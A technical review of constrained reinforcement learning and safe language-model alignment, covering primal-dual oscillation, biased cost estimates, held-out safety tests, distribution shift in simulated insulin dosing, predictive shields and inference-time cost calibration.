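Teams usually release the last iterate or a policy from near the end of training. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, warn that averages hide oscillation in the individual policies. A proof that the policies eventually converge doesn't help much either, because they can still oscillate by any amount during a finite run.

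A learner that changes p, the probability of the risky action, only gradually still swings around the budget like a pendulum, and with separate updates the swings grow. The Lagrangian of the two-action example can be written as

L = 0.3 + (p − 0.3)(1 − λ).

The learner raises L by changing p and lowers it by changing λ, and the solution is p = 0.3, λ = 1. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use a problem of this form to show how the last iterate fails to converge. If the learner updates both variables by simultaneous gradient steps with step size α, each update multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1 + α², and the iterates spiral away from it.

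With α = 0.1, the learner's distance from the solution grows by 0.5% per update. A learner that starts at p = 0.4 and λ = 1 is 0.1 from the solution. After about 220 updates it is 0.3 away, so p swings between 0 and 0.6. With smaller steps, the distance still grows, but more slowly.

### Regularised policies and multipliers

Ding and colleagues and Lu and colleagues stop the drift by adding two terms to the Lagrangian:

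J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) + τH(π) + (μ/2)λ².

H(π) is the policy's entropy, which is higher when the policy acts more randomly. The learner maximises the expression over π, so the entropy term favours more random policies. It also minimises the expression over λ, so the last term pulls λ towards zero. The constants τ and μ set the strength of these two terms.

Without the entropy term, no λ singles out the policy with p = 0.3 in the two-action example. With it, the best response is

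p = 1/(1 + e^((λ − 1)/τ)),

which falls smoothly as λ rises. Each λ now has exactly one best policy, and with τ = 0.1 the policy with p = 0.3 belongs to λ = 1.085.

The pull on λ makes it settle where J_C(π) − d = μλ, so the final policy is slightly over budget. With τ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, its cost is 0.311 against a budget of 0.3. Training with a budget of 0.289 instead brings the cost just below 0.3. Ding and colleagues likewise say that their methods can avoid any violation in the last iterate if designers suitably tighten the constraint.

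Regularisation works because it pulls the learner inwards by an amount proportional to α, while the outward drift is proportional to α². The pull therefore exceeds the drift when the steps are small enough, but small steps make training longer. A large τ usually lowers the reward because it makes the policy act too randomly, while a small τ makes the policy sensitive to errors in λ. In the example, if λ is 0.01 too low, the cost rises from 0.30 to 0.32 with τ = 0.1, and to 0.54 with τ = 0.01.

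Lu and colleagues build their algorithm from an older approach called dual descent:

1. For the current λ, the learner improves the policy on reward minus λ times cost, plus the entropy term.
2. It measures the policy's cost and adjusts λ.
3. After the last adjustment, it holds λ fixed, trains the policy until it is close to the best response, and returns that policy.

Earlier versions solved step 1 almost completely before each change in λ, which takes a lot of computation. Lu and colleagues prove that one policy update per change is enough, because each change is small enough for the policy to adjust to it.

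The table gives the number of policy updates each method needs to reach an error of ε, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors unless the rate itself is logarithmic.

| Method | Updates needed | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times as many |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | ln(1/ε) | a constant number more |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy update per change in λ | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times as many |
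| Lu and colleagues, the same with a well-trained starting policy | 1/ε^3.5 | 11 times as many |
| Lu and colleagues, policy almost fully trained for each λ | 1/ε² | 4 times as many |

The logarithmic rate looks by far the best, but its constants can be arbitrarily large for some problems. Both results by Ding and colleagues also assume that an episode can begin in any state, which for the delivery robot would include starting a shift wedged against a wall. Lu and colleagues drop that assumption but, like Ding and colleagues, still need a policy strictly within the budget.

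Lu and colleagues illustrate the difference on a two-action constrained bandit, a problem with only one state. A standard multiplier method from 2020 kept oscillating, while theirs converged to zero lost reward and zero violation. This confirms the mechanism in about the simplest setting possible. It provides little evidence about robots, because the proofs cover only small problems and policies built from fixed features, not deep networks. The rates in the table also assume that the learner can evaluate each policy exactly.

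Even where the proofs apply, they allow a violation of order ε. A last-iterate guarantee is therefore a reason to expect a single policy near the budget, but the team still has to find out whether that policy's cost is over or under it.

### Predicting the next update

Optimistic methods instead deal with the drift by taking a trial step first. The learner takes this step using its most recent information, then returns to where it started and takes the real step using the policy and multiplier from the trial. Since the learner is circling the solution, looking ahead turns its steps slightly inwards. With plain gradient steps and α = 0.1, the distance from the solution in the two-action example shrinks by about 0.5% per update instead of growing by 0.5%.

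Li and colleagues apply this idea to language models, where developers normally deploy the model from the end of training. They point out that the usual updates for training language models under a constraint, including those of Safe RLHF, have no last-iterate guarantee. They prove that the last iterate of the optimistic version would converge to the best feasible policy if the learner could freely set the probability of every answer to every prompt. For a real neural network, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of that policy. The size of the neighbourhood depends on the errors in the learner's estimates and on how closely the network can represent the ideal policy.

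Only the second part applies in practice, and it does not show whether the model meets its budget. When a constraint affects the solution, the best feasible policy usually meets the budget exactly, so a neighbourhood around that policy normally includes others that exceed it. A team would have to know the size of the neighbourhood to choose a safe margin.

### Costs learned from old data

All these methods adjust λ using an estimate of the current policy's cost. On-policy methods get this estimate from new episodes. Off-policy methods need fewer new episodes because they reuse those from earlier policies. They train a network on the stored episodes to predict the future cost of each action, and its predictions can be consistently too low.

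*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this bias to the policy choosing actions with low estimated costs. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the network's estimate for each is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The estimates are right on average. But if the policy picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate is 8 three times out of four, so it averages 9. With ten such actions, the average is almost exactly 8. The network then uses these low estimates as targets when it learns the costs of earlier states, so the error can build up.

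Errors of this size do more harm to cost estimates than to reward estimates. A reward estimate can be far off and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly, but the learner has to compare a cost estimate with a fixed budget. If the estimate is 24, the true cost is 27 and the budget is 25, the learner lowers λ when it should raise it.

Wu and colleagues measured the bias by running each policy for 100 test episodes during training and comparing the resulting costs with the network's prediction. On both example tasks, SAC-Lagrangian, a common off-policy multiplier method, severely underestimated its costs and did badly at staying within the budget.

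One remedy is to train several cost networks and use their average prediction plus k times the standard deviation of their predictions. If four networks predict 20, 22, 24 and 26, the average is 23 and the standard deviation is 2.2. With k = 2, the learner uses a cost estimate of 27.5 and raises λ, while with k = 0.5 it uses 24.1 and lowers λ. In tests, larger values of k generally lowered costs, but very large ones also limited the reward. With k = 0, the learner violated the constraint much more often and failed to find a feasible final policy on two tasks.

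The corrected estimate can still be lower than the true cost. The networks share a design and a dataset and differ only in their starting weights, so they can all make the same error. On a button-pressing task where costs were rare, the corrected estimate was meant to overestimate the cost but did not do so early in training.

Wu and colleagues also tried their method on an advertising platform that allowed only one policy update a week, so each policy ran unchanged for seven days. The constraint was a target return for each advertiser, and the released policies missed many of these targets. In the last two weeks, the method had a violation rate of 17% to 18%, compared with 19.5% to 23% for four other methods, and it brought in more than twice as much revenue as any of them.

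### Removing randomness and choosing a checkpoint

During training, a policy acts partly at random so that the learner can discover better actions. Teams often remove this randomness at release and let the policy always take its most probable action, which changes both the policy and its cost. In the two-action example, a policy that takes the risky action 30% of the time would never take it after this change, and would earn nothing. With a budget of 0.6, the best policy takes the risky action 60% of the time. Without randomness, it would take that action every time and exceed the budget.

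The same can happen with a language model. Suppose a model answers some prompt with one harmful answer 40% of the time and with each of three safe answers 20% of the time. If the team sets the model to always give its most probable answer, the harmful share for that prompt rises from 40% to 100%. The last-iterate guarantees do not apply to a model set this way, because the policies they describe are deliberately random. A team should therefore test the policy with exactly the settings it will use in deployment.

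Another error arises when a team saves many versions of the policy, called checkpoints, and releases the one with the lowest measured cost. Suppose 20 checkpoints of the delivery robot all have a true average of 10 collisions a shift, and the team tests each one long enough for a standard error of 0.5. The lowest of the 20 results will be about 9.1 on average. The chosen checkpoint then appears to be 0.9 collisions below the budget, but the difference is due to chance and its true average is still 10. Stopping training when the cost curve dips below the budget has the same effect.

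### Training and evaluation in SafeOR-Gym

In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence of how far training records and final policies can differ. Their benchmark covers industrial planning problems such as scheduling power plants, managing stock and blending chemicals. They trained eight algorithms and compared average results from the last training epoch with averages from ten evaluation episodes in the same environment. They counted a gap as significant if the two figures differed by more than 100 and by more than 30%.

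Across eight test problems, they report ten significant gaps in cost:

| Algorithm | Problems with a significant cost gap |
|---|---|
| P3O | stock management, both versions of maintenance scheduling, blending |
| FOCOPS | both versions of maintenance scheduling, blending |
| SAC-Lagrangian | power plant scheduling, grid storage |
| SAC with PID control | grid storage |

The count includes differences in either direction, so a gap does not always mean that the final policy was worse than its training record. But the threshold of 100 is four times the budget of 25 that Ramanujam and colleagues use to judge feasibility. A policy with a cost of 20 in training and 110 in evaluation would be far over budget, yet would not count as having a significant gap. The ten gaps are therefore only the largest ones. Policies rarely met the budget. The best algorithm, TRPO-Lagrangian, met it in five problems,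 and SAC with PID control in one.

Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that replayed data explains the gaps in the SAC methods, which fits the findings of Wu and colleagues. For P3O, they suspect that the penalty adapts too late or too erratically. They attribute the FOCOPS gaps mainly to cautious updates that limit the reward. This is not convincing, because all three FOCOPS gaps with an evident link to safety are gaps in cost. No separate experiment tests any of these explanations.

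Removing randomness is another possible cause of the gaps, because in these problems a small change in an action can make a plan infeasible, for example by triggering a different sequence of tasks. Chance in the evaluation is a less likely cause for most of the gaps, because all but one of the problems are deterministic and the results usually varied little between episodes.

### A test on held-out data

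A team can avoid relying on the training record by testing the exact policy it intends to release on data that played no part in training. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build such a test into the training of language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, works as follows:

1. It splits the prompts into a training set and a test set.
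2. It trains a candidate model on the training set under a deliberately strict constraint. The average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation of costs must stay within the budget.
3. It has the candidate answer the test prompts and calculates an upper bound on the candidate's true average cost.
4. It returns the candidate if the bound is within the budget. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the team can keep its previous model.

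The upper bound in step 3 is

U = m + t·s/√n,

where m is the average cost of the n test answers, s is their standard deviation, and t comes from Student's t-distribution for the chosen confidence. With 4,000 test prompts and 90% confidence, the amount added to the average is only 2% of the standard deviation. The stricter constraint in step 2 makes the candidate more likely to pass. It also allows for the fact that a model looks safer on prompts that the learner has already used many times.

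Chittepu and colleagues prove that the method returns a model over budget with a probability of at most δ, which is 10% in their experiments. This probability is calculated over all runs of the procedure, including those where the model fails the test, so it doesn't limit the share of released models that are over budget. If a team's training always produced models slightly over budget, up to 10% of them would pass the test, and every model the team released would be over budget.

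In 30 trials with a small model, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that exceeded the budget. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, so the strict constraint in training, not the test, must have kept them within budget. If the trials were independent, 30 successes would rule out a failure rate above 9.5% with 95% confidence, which is just enough to support the promised limit of 10%.

A second experiment used a larger model and five budgets between 0 and −12, with one training run for each. Safe RLHF met the budgets of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. On 100 new prompts, a GPT-4 judge rated HC-RLHF's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%, despite the extra caution. It rated them more harmless in 46% of cases and less harmless in 29%.

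The guarantee covers the average score from the cost model, so it doesn't account for that model's errors. It also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. The formula for U assumes that the average of the test costs follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable with thousands of answers but can fail badly with a few episodes. For example, suppose a robot with a budget of 25 has a cost of 400 in 10% of its episodes and zero in the rest, for an average of 40. There is a 12% chance that 20 test episodes will all have zero cost. The standard deviation and U are then both zero, and the robot passes. The test therefore passes this over-budget robot 12% of the time, although it is supposed to make that mistake at most 5% of the time.

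### How much margin a test needs

Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that needs no normal distribution, only independent samples and a known range of costs. For costs between 0 and 1, n samples and a permitted failure probability δ, the true average is at most the measured average plus

√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

except with probability δ. With 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, the margin is √(2.996/2,000), or about 0.039. If the budget is 0.1, the measured average must therefore be about 0.061 or less.

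If the team compares 20 checkpoints on the same samples and might release any that passes, the bound has to hold for all 20 at once. The team can ensure this by dividing δ by 20, which raises the margin to about 0.055.

| Held-out samples | Checkpoints compared | Margin | Highest measured average that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.039 | 0.061 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.019 | 0.081 |
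| 4,000 | 20 | 0.027 | 0.073 |

The team could also choose a checkpoint using one set of samples and test only that checkpoint on another. The test then needs only the smaller margin for a single checkpoint, however many the team considered.

Repeated attempts need the same correction. If a team trains 20 candidates in turn that are all over budget, and each has a 5% chance of passing a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A team that plans to retrain after a failure should decide in advance how many attempts it will make and divide δ among them.

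The margin also affects how the team should train. Suppose each answer has a cost of 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not. To pass the single-checkpoint test with 1,000 samples 95% of the time, a model needs a true average cost of about 0.05, half the budget of 0.1. A learner that settles at the budget, as constrained algorithms tend to, will almost always fail. The t-test is less demanding and would pass a measured average of up to about 0.085, but only because it relies on the normal approximation.

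Hoeffding's bound requires many test episodes for robots because the range of possible costs is wide. An episode of 1,000 steps can have a total cost anywhere from 0 to 1,000. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot meets a budget of 25 would take about 2,400 test episodes, even if none of them incurred any cost. Evaluations with ten episodes, like those in SafeOR-Gym, are far too small to give this assurance.

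## When deployment differs from training

A held-out test can show whether a policy meets its budget, but only under the conditions of the test. The delivery robot averaged 10 collisions a shift at its training site and 13 in the customer's building with the same policy.

### Why a satisfied constraint may not carry over

A policy's expected cost depends on the environment as well as on the policy. Write J_C(π, P) for the expected cost of a policy π when the environment has transition probabilities P. Training enforces

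J_C(π, P_train) ≤ d,

but users need J_C(π, P_use) ≤ d. The first inequality guarantees the second only if the two environments are very similar or the policy has a large margin.

*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses a bound on how much a policy's discounted cost can differ between two environments. If their rewards, costs, starting states and transition probabilities each differ by at most ε, the policy's cost differs by at most εL, where L = 1/(1 − γ) + 2γ/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, L is 19,900, so a difference of 0.001 allows the cost to change by almost 20, out of a maximum of 100 if no step costs more than 1. This is a worst case, but small differences do build up over an episode, and a robot that drifts slightly further at every step can end up in places it never visited in training.

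A policy trained in several environments can still exceed its cost budget after deployment if the constraint covers only the average cost across them. Suppose the delivery robot trains in ten buildings and has 5 collisions a shift in each of nine and 55 in the tenth. Its average is exactly 10, so it meets the budget, but a customer whose building resembles the tenth would get about 55.

The multiplier λ responds to excess cost only during training. It affects how the policy network's weights change, but a standard network takes only the robot's current state as input and outputs action probabilities. Suppose a released policy in the two-action example takes the risky action 30% of the time, and that action costs 2 in deployment instead of 1. The average cost rises to 0.6, against a budget of 0.3, and stays there. To respond, the system would need a record of costs in deployment, a rule for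 updating λ, and a policy whose actions depend on λ.

### Eight algorithms and nine new patients

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured this loss of safety in simulated diabetes care. Every five minutes, a policy recommends an insulin dose and a meal size to keep a virtual patient's blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Its inputs include the glucose reading, the insulin still active and the time since the last meal, but not the patient's sensitivity to insulin or speed of absorption.

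The simulator covers type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, and type 2 with and without one. Each of these three settings has a cohort of ten children, one of ten adolescents and one of ten adults, for nine cohorts in total. For each cohort, Kwon and colleagues used eight constrained algorithms to train policies on the first patient only. Each episode lasted one day and had a cost budget of 100, and training ran for 5 million steps, or more than 47 simulated years. They then tested the policies on the other nine patients for seven days at a time, without further training.

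The table shows averages over all cohorts and three training runs. Time in range is the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index is close to 0 at a reading of 112 and rises faster below that than above it, reaching about 23 at 50 and 12 at 200.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
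|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Kwon and colleagues count glucose control as safe when time in range is above 80% and the risk index is below 5. Seven algorithms met both requirements on the training patient, but none met either on the new patients. PPO-Lagrangian's time in range fell by 10 percentage points, or about 2.4 more hours a day outside the safe range. PCPO did not get worse, but only because it had failed to learn the task.

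The figures for the training patient also come from seven-day runs, so the longer test does not explain the drop. The choice of algorithm also makes little difference. The seven algorithms that learned the task include multiplier methods, trust-region methods and methods that project each update back towards the constraint, and all of them lost between 8 and 13 points.

Training each policy on a single patient makes this a severe test, because nothing in training rewards the policy for treating other patients well. The results show that safety with one patient does not carry over to others. The study does not include policies trained on several patients per cohort, so it does not show how much a more varied training set would help.

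The outcomes are also clinical measures, not the training cost, which adds up penalties for high, low and rapidly changing glucose. Kwon and colleagues found that policies with a lower cost also had a lower risk index, but they do not report how the cost on new patients compares with the budget of 100 per day. The clinical measures matter more for a patient, but they don't show how far each policy exceeded the constraint it trained under.

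### A shield that predicts glucose

Retraining on each new patient by trial and error would be unethical, so Kwon and colleagues left the policies unchanged and added a shield. At each decision it works as follows:

1. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the shield recommends carbohydrates (15 g, for example) and suppresses all insulin doses.
2. If glucose is between 60 and 80, it makes no predictions and relies on the policy. In this zone, small prediction errors could trigger one unnecessary correction after another.
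3. If glucose is 80 or above, it takes the policy's most probable insulin doses and pairs each one with every possible meal size.
4. For each pair, a learned model predicts the patient's glucose over a horizon of up to two hours.
5. The shield penalises a pair if the lowest predicted value is below 80 or the highest is above a limit set somewhat under 180.
6. The system then chooses an action using the adjusted probabilities.

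The prediction model adapts to each patient without retraining. Its several component models each predict a glucose curve, and it calculates the mixture of these curves that best fits the patient's recent readings. It therefore needs a continuous record of that patient's glucose, insulin and meals.

The smallest penalty used, 5, multiplies an action's weight by e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, before the system rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. When every action the shield has checked looks unsafe, the penalty can backfire by shifting probability to actions the shield never checked. If the checked actions have 99% of the probability and all receive the penalty, the unchecked actions rise from 1% to 60% after rescaling. A separate rule discourages large insulin doses while glucose is between 70 and 180, which reduces this danger but does not help at higher readings.

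The shield comes with a guarantee against low glucose. It assumes that, with probability at least 1 − α, the model does not overestimate glucose by more than ε at any point within the horizon. If the shield accepts only actions with a predicted minimum of at least 70 + ε, then whenever the assumption holds,

true glucose ≥ predicted glucose − ε ≥ 70.

With the threshold at 80, ε is 10 mg/dL. Kwon and colleagues chose this margin because it is about twice the model's root mean squared error of 4.4. But in a separate test on unseen data, the average absolute error ranged from 8 for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 for children with type 1, and it was above 10 in five of the nine cohorts. The assumption could still hold, because average absolute error includes underestimates, which are harmless here. With an average error of 30, however, overestimates above 10 can be rare only if nearly all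 the large errors are underestimates. Kwon and colleagues do not estimate α, so the guarantee remains conditional.

Even a small α would matter over time, because it applies to each decision separately. A seven-day test has 2,016 decisions, so if the shield checked them all and α were 1%, the guarantee would allow about 20 of them to lead to low glucose.

### How much the shield helped

The table shows the shield's effect on the new patients. The first number in each cell is the change in time in range, in percentage points. The second is the change in the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of glucose as a percentage of its mean), so a negative value means steadier glucose.

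| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | +8.1, −3.2 | +14.2, −5.5 | +4.5, +4.4 |
| CPO | +4.7, −2.6 | +13.5, −6.7 | +5.2, −2.8 |
| RCPO | +6.9, −3.9 | +12.7, −0.8 | +0.9, +5.0 |
| CRPO | +7.8, −1.2 | +8.0, 0.0 | +11.8, −7.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | +5.8, −0.4 | +4.1, −0.8 | +0.7, +5.5 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1, −4.3 | +3.5, −0.4 | +5.4, −1.5 |
| CUP | −0.2, −0.7 | +4.2, +0.5 | +3.7, −3.9 |
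| PCPO | −0.1, −3.6 | +2.0, −0.1 | +2.9, −0.5 |

The gains of about 14 points come only from type 2 patients with a pump, for whom the shield raised CPO's time in range to 95%. For type 1, Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 6.1 points, which matches their figures only if CUP and PCPO are left out. The average over all eight algorithms is 4.5 points.

In type 1 patients, the shield slightly reduced time in range for CUP and PCPO. It can only reweight the actions a policy proposes, so it can't help when nearly all of them are bad, and PCPO's time in range was at or below 45% in every group. Among type 2 patients without a pump, the shield increased time in range for three multiplier methods but made glucose more variable. Kwon and colleagues think the variability increased because the shield recommends carbohydrates when glucose is falling towards a dangerous level, and glucose then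 rises sharply. This fits the detailed results for PPO-Lagrangian, in which low-glucose events fell from 17.4% to 9.4%.

A simpler shield with fixed rules, similar to the safety features of commercial insulin pumps, often made results worse. For type 1 patients under PPO-Lagrangian, it cut low-glucose events from 13.3% to 3.5% but raised high-glucose events from 2.0% to 14.2%. Its rules react to the current reading, but insulin acts over hours, so some of the predictive shield's advantage must come from predicting future glucose levels.

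In the main tests, simulated patients always follow the recommendations. When they followed only half, the shield still added between 2 and 5 points of time in range. But Kwon and colleagues reported results for whichever penalty worked best for each algorithm and level of compliance, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. The researchers also warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the predictions. The shield made the evaluations more than 30 times slower. This matters little with five minutes between decisions, but a fast-moving robot would need a quicker implementation.

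### What other remedies need to observe

A shield works only if someone can predict the effects of an action before the policy takes it. Other remedies require different information, and the information a team has often determines which remedies it can use.

| Remedy | Needed before release | Observed in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive shield | a model of how the patient or robot responds | current state and recent history |
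| Robust training | a set of environments that includes the real one | nothing beyond the policy's usual inputs |
| Constrained meta-learning | a policy for each type of environment, and one that is safe in all of them | reward and cost of each episode |
| Multiplier updated in use | a policy whose actions respond to λ | reward and cost of each step |
| Multiplier calibrated for a language model | a cost model and typical prompts | the cost model's score for each candidate answer |

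### Training for a set of environments

A robust CMDP replaces the single training environment with a set U of possible ones, and the budget has to hold in each:

maximise the lowest J_R(π, P) over all P in U, subject to J_C(π, P) ≤ d for every P in U.

Suppose the delivery robot delivers 10x parcels a shift at speed x, and has 5x, 10x or 20x collisions depending on the building. If the average over the three buildings must stay within a budget of 10 collisions a shift, the robot can travel at a speed of 0.86 and deliver 8.6 parcels, but it has 17 collisions in the worst building. The robust constraint keeps collisions to at most 10 in every building, which limits the speed to 0.5. The robot then delivers only 5 parcels, even in the easiest building, where it could have delivered 20 within the budget.

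To train such a policy, Ni and Kamgarpour adopt a method from Xu and Zhu that measures the cost in every environment before each update, then adjusts the policy for the environment with the largest violation. CERL applied the same principle to a single environment that was not fully known, judging each policy by the worst of its learned world models.

Robust training is the only remedy here that still works when nobody can measure costs after release. It requires designers to anticipate the conditions of use, because a building with 30x collisions would break the budget at a speed of 0.5. It also requires that some policy be safe in every environment. The delivery robot always has one, since it can stand still, but an insulin policy has no such option because too much insulin and too little are both harmful. A dose that suits one patient may also be dangerous for another for whom the policy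 receives the same inputs. If patients differ enough, no fixed policy will be safe for all of them, and the system has to learn which kind of patient it is treating.

### Starting safe and adapting

Ni and Kamgarpour combine a robust policy with learning after deployment. Their method is a form of constrained meta-learning, which trains a system on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. In the simulator, the learner samples many environments and keeps a smaller, representative set. It trains a high-reward policy for each environment in this set, and one policy that is safe in all of them by some margin.

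In the real environment, the learner starts with the safe policy. It then picks the candidate with the highest predicted reward and runs a mixture that follows the candidate with probability w and the safe policy otherwise. If the observed rewards or costs differ from the predictions by more than chance would explain, the learner discards the candidate and tries the next. Otherwise, it raises w in stages until it follows the candidate almost all the time.

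The margin of the safe policy limits the first step. Suppose that policy has 4 collisions a shift, the budget is 10, and no candidate could have more than 40. The mixture is certain to meet the budget if

4(1 − w) + 40w ≤ 10,

which gives w ≤ 1/6. Ni and Kamgarpour use a more cautious version of this rule.

They prove that, with high probability, every mixture the learner uses is within the budget and the learner approaches the best policy. They also prove that, in general, no method could need substantially fewer samples. But the guarantee limits only the expected cost. Each episode uses a single policy from the mixture, so the robot in the example could have 40 collisions in one shift out of six.

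The guarantee also requires a lot of evidence. With γ = 0.99, a safety margin of 10, 100,000 planned episodes and a 1% failure parameter, the formula requires the learner to run the safe policy for about 56,000 episodes before it first raises w. When environments vary evenly in many respects, the number of policies to consider grows so fast that training in advance brings little benefit. The real environment must also come from the same distribution as the simulated ones. In the experiment, which used a 7-by-7 grid, the method explored safely and learned faster than an earlier constrained meta-learning method and constrained methods without prior training. This supports the idea but provides little evidence about how the method would work with robots or patients.

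### Updating the multiplier in use

A system can also keep adjusting λ after release. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) does this with a network whose weights stay fixed. In-context reinforcement learning trains a network on records of other learners improving at many tasks. On a new task, the network takes the history of its own attempts as input and changes its behaviour accordingly.

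Their method, A-Lag, adds a second output that predicts the immediate cost of each action. It multiplies the network's probability for an action by e^(−λĉ), where ĉ is that predicted cost, and rescales. If two actions are equally likely and have predicted costs of 1 and 0, then λ = 2 reduces the probability of the costly one from 50% to 12%. After each episode, A-Lag updates λ from the total cost G:

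λ ← λ + η(G − d)/B,

where B is the largest budget used in training, and λ must stay between 0 and a preset maximum. This is the ordinary multiplier update, but with costs from actual use.

The tests compared A-Lag with Safe AD, the same kind of network without the multiplier, on five simulated tasks with hidden features. The tasks were a dark room with an unseen goal and obstacles, two navigation tasks in which the robot cannot sense hazards until it touches them, and two running tasks with an unknown speed limit. A-Lag had a lower average cost on all five tasks and a lower final return on four. On the four-legged Ant robot, it exceeded the budget in 18% of episodes, compared with 36% for Safe AD, and its return was 18% lower. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, it exceeded the budget more often (16% against 12%) but by less each time.

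Not all of this is due to the multiplier. A-Lag cut violations on Ant to 21% even with λ held at zero, where it acts exactly like its underlying network, which has the same design and training objective as Safe AD. Most of the difference on Ant therefore probably comes from chance variation between training runs, since each method had only three. Comparing the adaptive λ with λ = 0 is more informative. The adaptive λ lowered the share of episodes over budget on all five tasks and the average cost on four. On Ant, violations became rarer but larger, with the average excess over the budget rising from 1.6 to 2.2.

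A-Lag can react only after something has gone wrong. λ starts at zero in every deployment, so the first episode has no added protection. Violations fell after that episode on every task. The predicted cost also covers only the next step. This suits a speed limit, where speeding incurs a cost immediately, but it would work badly for insulin, which can cause dangerously low glucose an hour or two after the dose. Kwon and colleagues state that the method does not guarantee that a policy meets the budget.

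### Calibrating a language model without retraining

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents LARA, a method that applies a multiplier λ while a language model generates answers and leaves the model's weights unchanged. LARA scores each candidate answer by its helpfulness reward r minus λ times its cost c. It passes that score to an existing procedure for choosing answers, such as best-of-N, which generates N complete answers and returns the one with the highest score.

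To set λ, the team collects a small set of prompts and has the model answer each several times. It then considers an ideal policy that changes the original model's probability of each answer in proportion to

e^((r − λc)/β),

where β controls how closely the policy stays to the original model. The expected cost of this policy can only fall or stay the same as λ rises, so a simple search finds the λ at which it equals the budget. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the estimate of λ is accurate if there are enough prompts and answers.

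They say λ has an exact expected-cost interpretation for methods that choose between whole answers, such as best-of-N, but is only a heuristic for methods that steer the model one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. But the exact result applies to the ideal policy, and best-of-N can have a very different cost. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time and a safe one otherwise. The harmful answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and the safe answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0. With β = 1 and a cost budget of 0.2, the calibrated λ is 0.19. The harmful answer still scores higher (1.81 against 1), so best-of-N returns it whenever it appears among the candidates. That happens 19% of the time with two candidates, 34% with four and 57% with eight. As with the two corridors, a fixed weight on cost makes the selection favour one option outright, so a team has to measure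 the cost of best-of-N separately.

In the experiments, LARA improved the tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness. Best-of-N gave the best results among the methods that leave the weights unchanged and nearly matched models fine-tuned for the same purpose.

Unlike A-Lag, LARA does not adjust λ in response to costs after deployment. Chittepu and colleagues warn that the calibration may be sensitive to differences between the calibration prompts and those that users send. If a model calibrated on homework questions starts receiving medical ones, its average cost can rise while λ stays the same. The team can collect some of the new prompts and recalculate λ, which takes much less computation than retraining. That corrects for the change in prompts, but if the cost model underestimates the harm in medical answers, the new λ will also be too low.

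## Specifying a cost for harm that is hard to measure

Every method described so far takes the cost as given, even when it comes from a cost model that underrates the harm in medical answers. A sensor can measure torque or speed, but people have to judge the harm of risky overtaking, or of advice that could get someone hurt, and turn that judgement into a number that may be wrong.

### Whether constraints only move the problem

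Critics object that a constraint only moves the specification problem from the reward to the cost, as the uncounted vase in Safety Gym illustrated. Ray and colleagues reply that designers can learn costs from human judgements. This does not refute the objection, because a learned cost can also be wrong, but it shows that a constraint needs no new kind of data.

In the rest of their reply, they conjecture that keeping cost and reward apart would make safety requirements easier to learn and to carry over to new tasks, and that learners would meet them more robustly. They argue that learning would be easier because algorithms usually need less data when they build in knowledge of a problem's structure, which narrows the search to a more useful set of solutions. They regard the division of behaviour into "do"s and "don't"s as knowledge of this kind. As an example of transfer, they give the rule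 against striking people, which applies whatever a robot is building.

A narrower search may be faster, but it can miss the right answer. If a learner considers only costs based on contact, it may quickly find a good rule against collisions, but it will never find one against blocking a fire exit. The transfer example is also a favourable case, because other rules depend on the task. A speed limit that suits a robot carrying parcels may be far too high for the same robot carrying boiling water.

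How strong the reply is therefore depends on how well people can specify costs in practice. They have four main sources, and each leaves something open:

| Source of the cost | What people supply | What the data leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Event counts | a list of unsafe events | any harm missing from the list |
| Safe demonstrations | runs by a skilled, safe expert | why the expert avoided something |
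| Labels on episodes | a verdict of safe or unsafe | which step was to blame |
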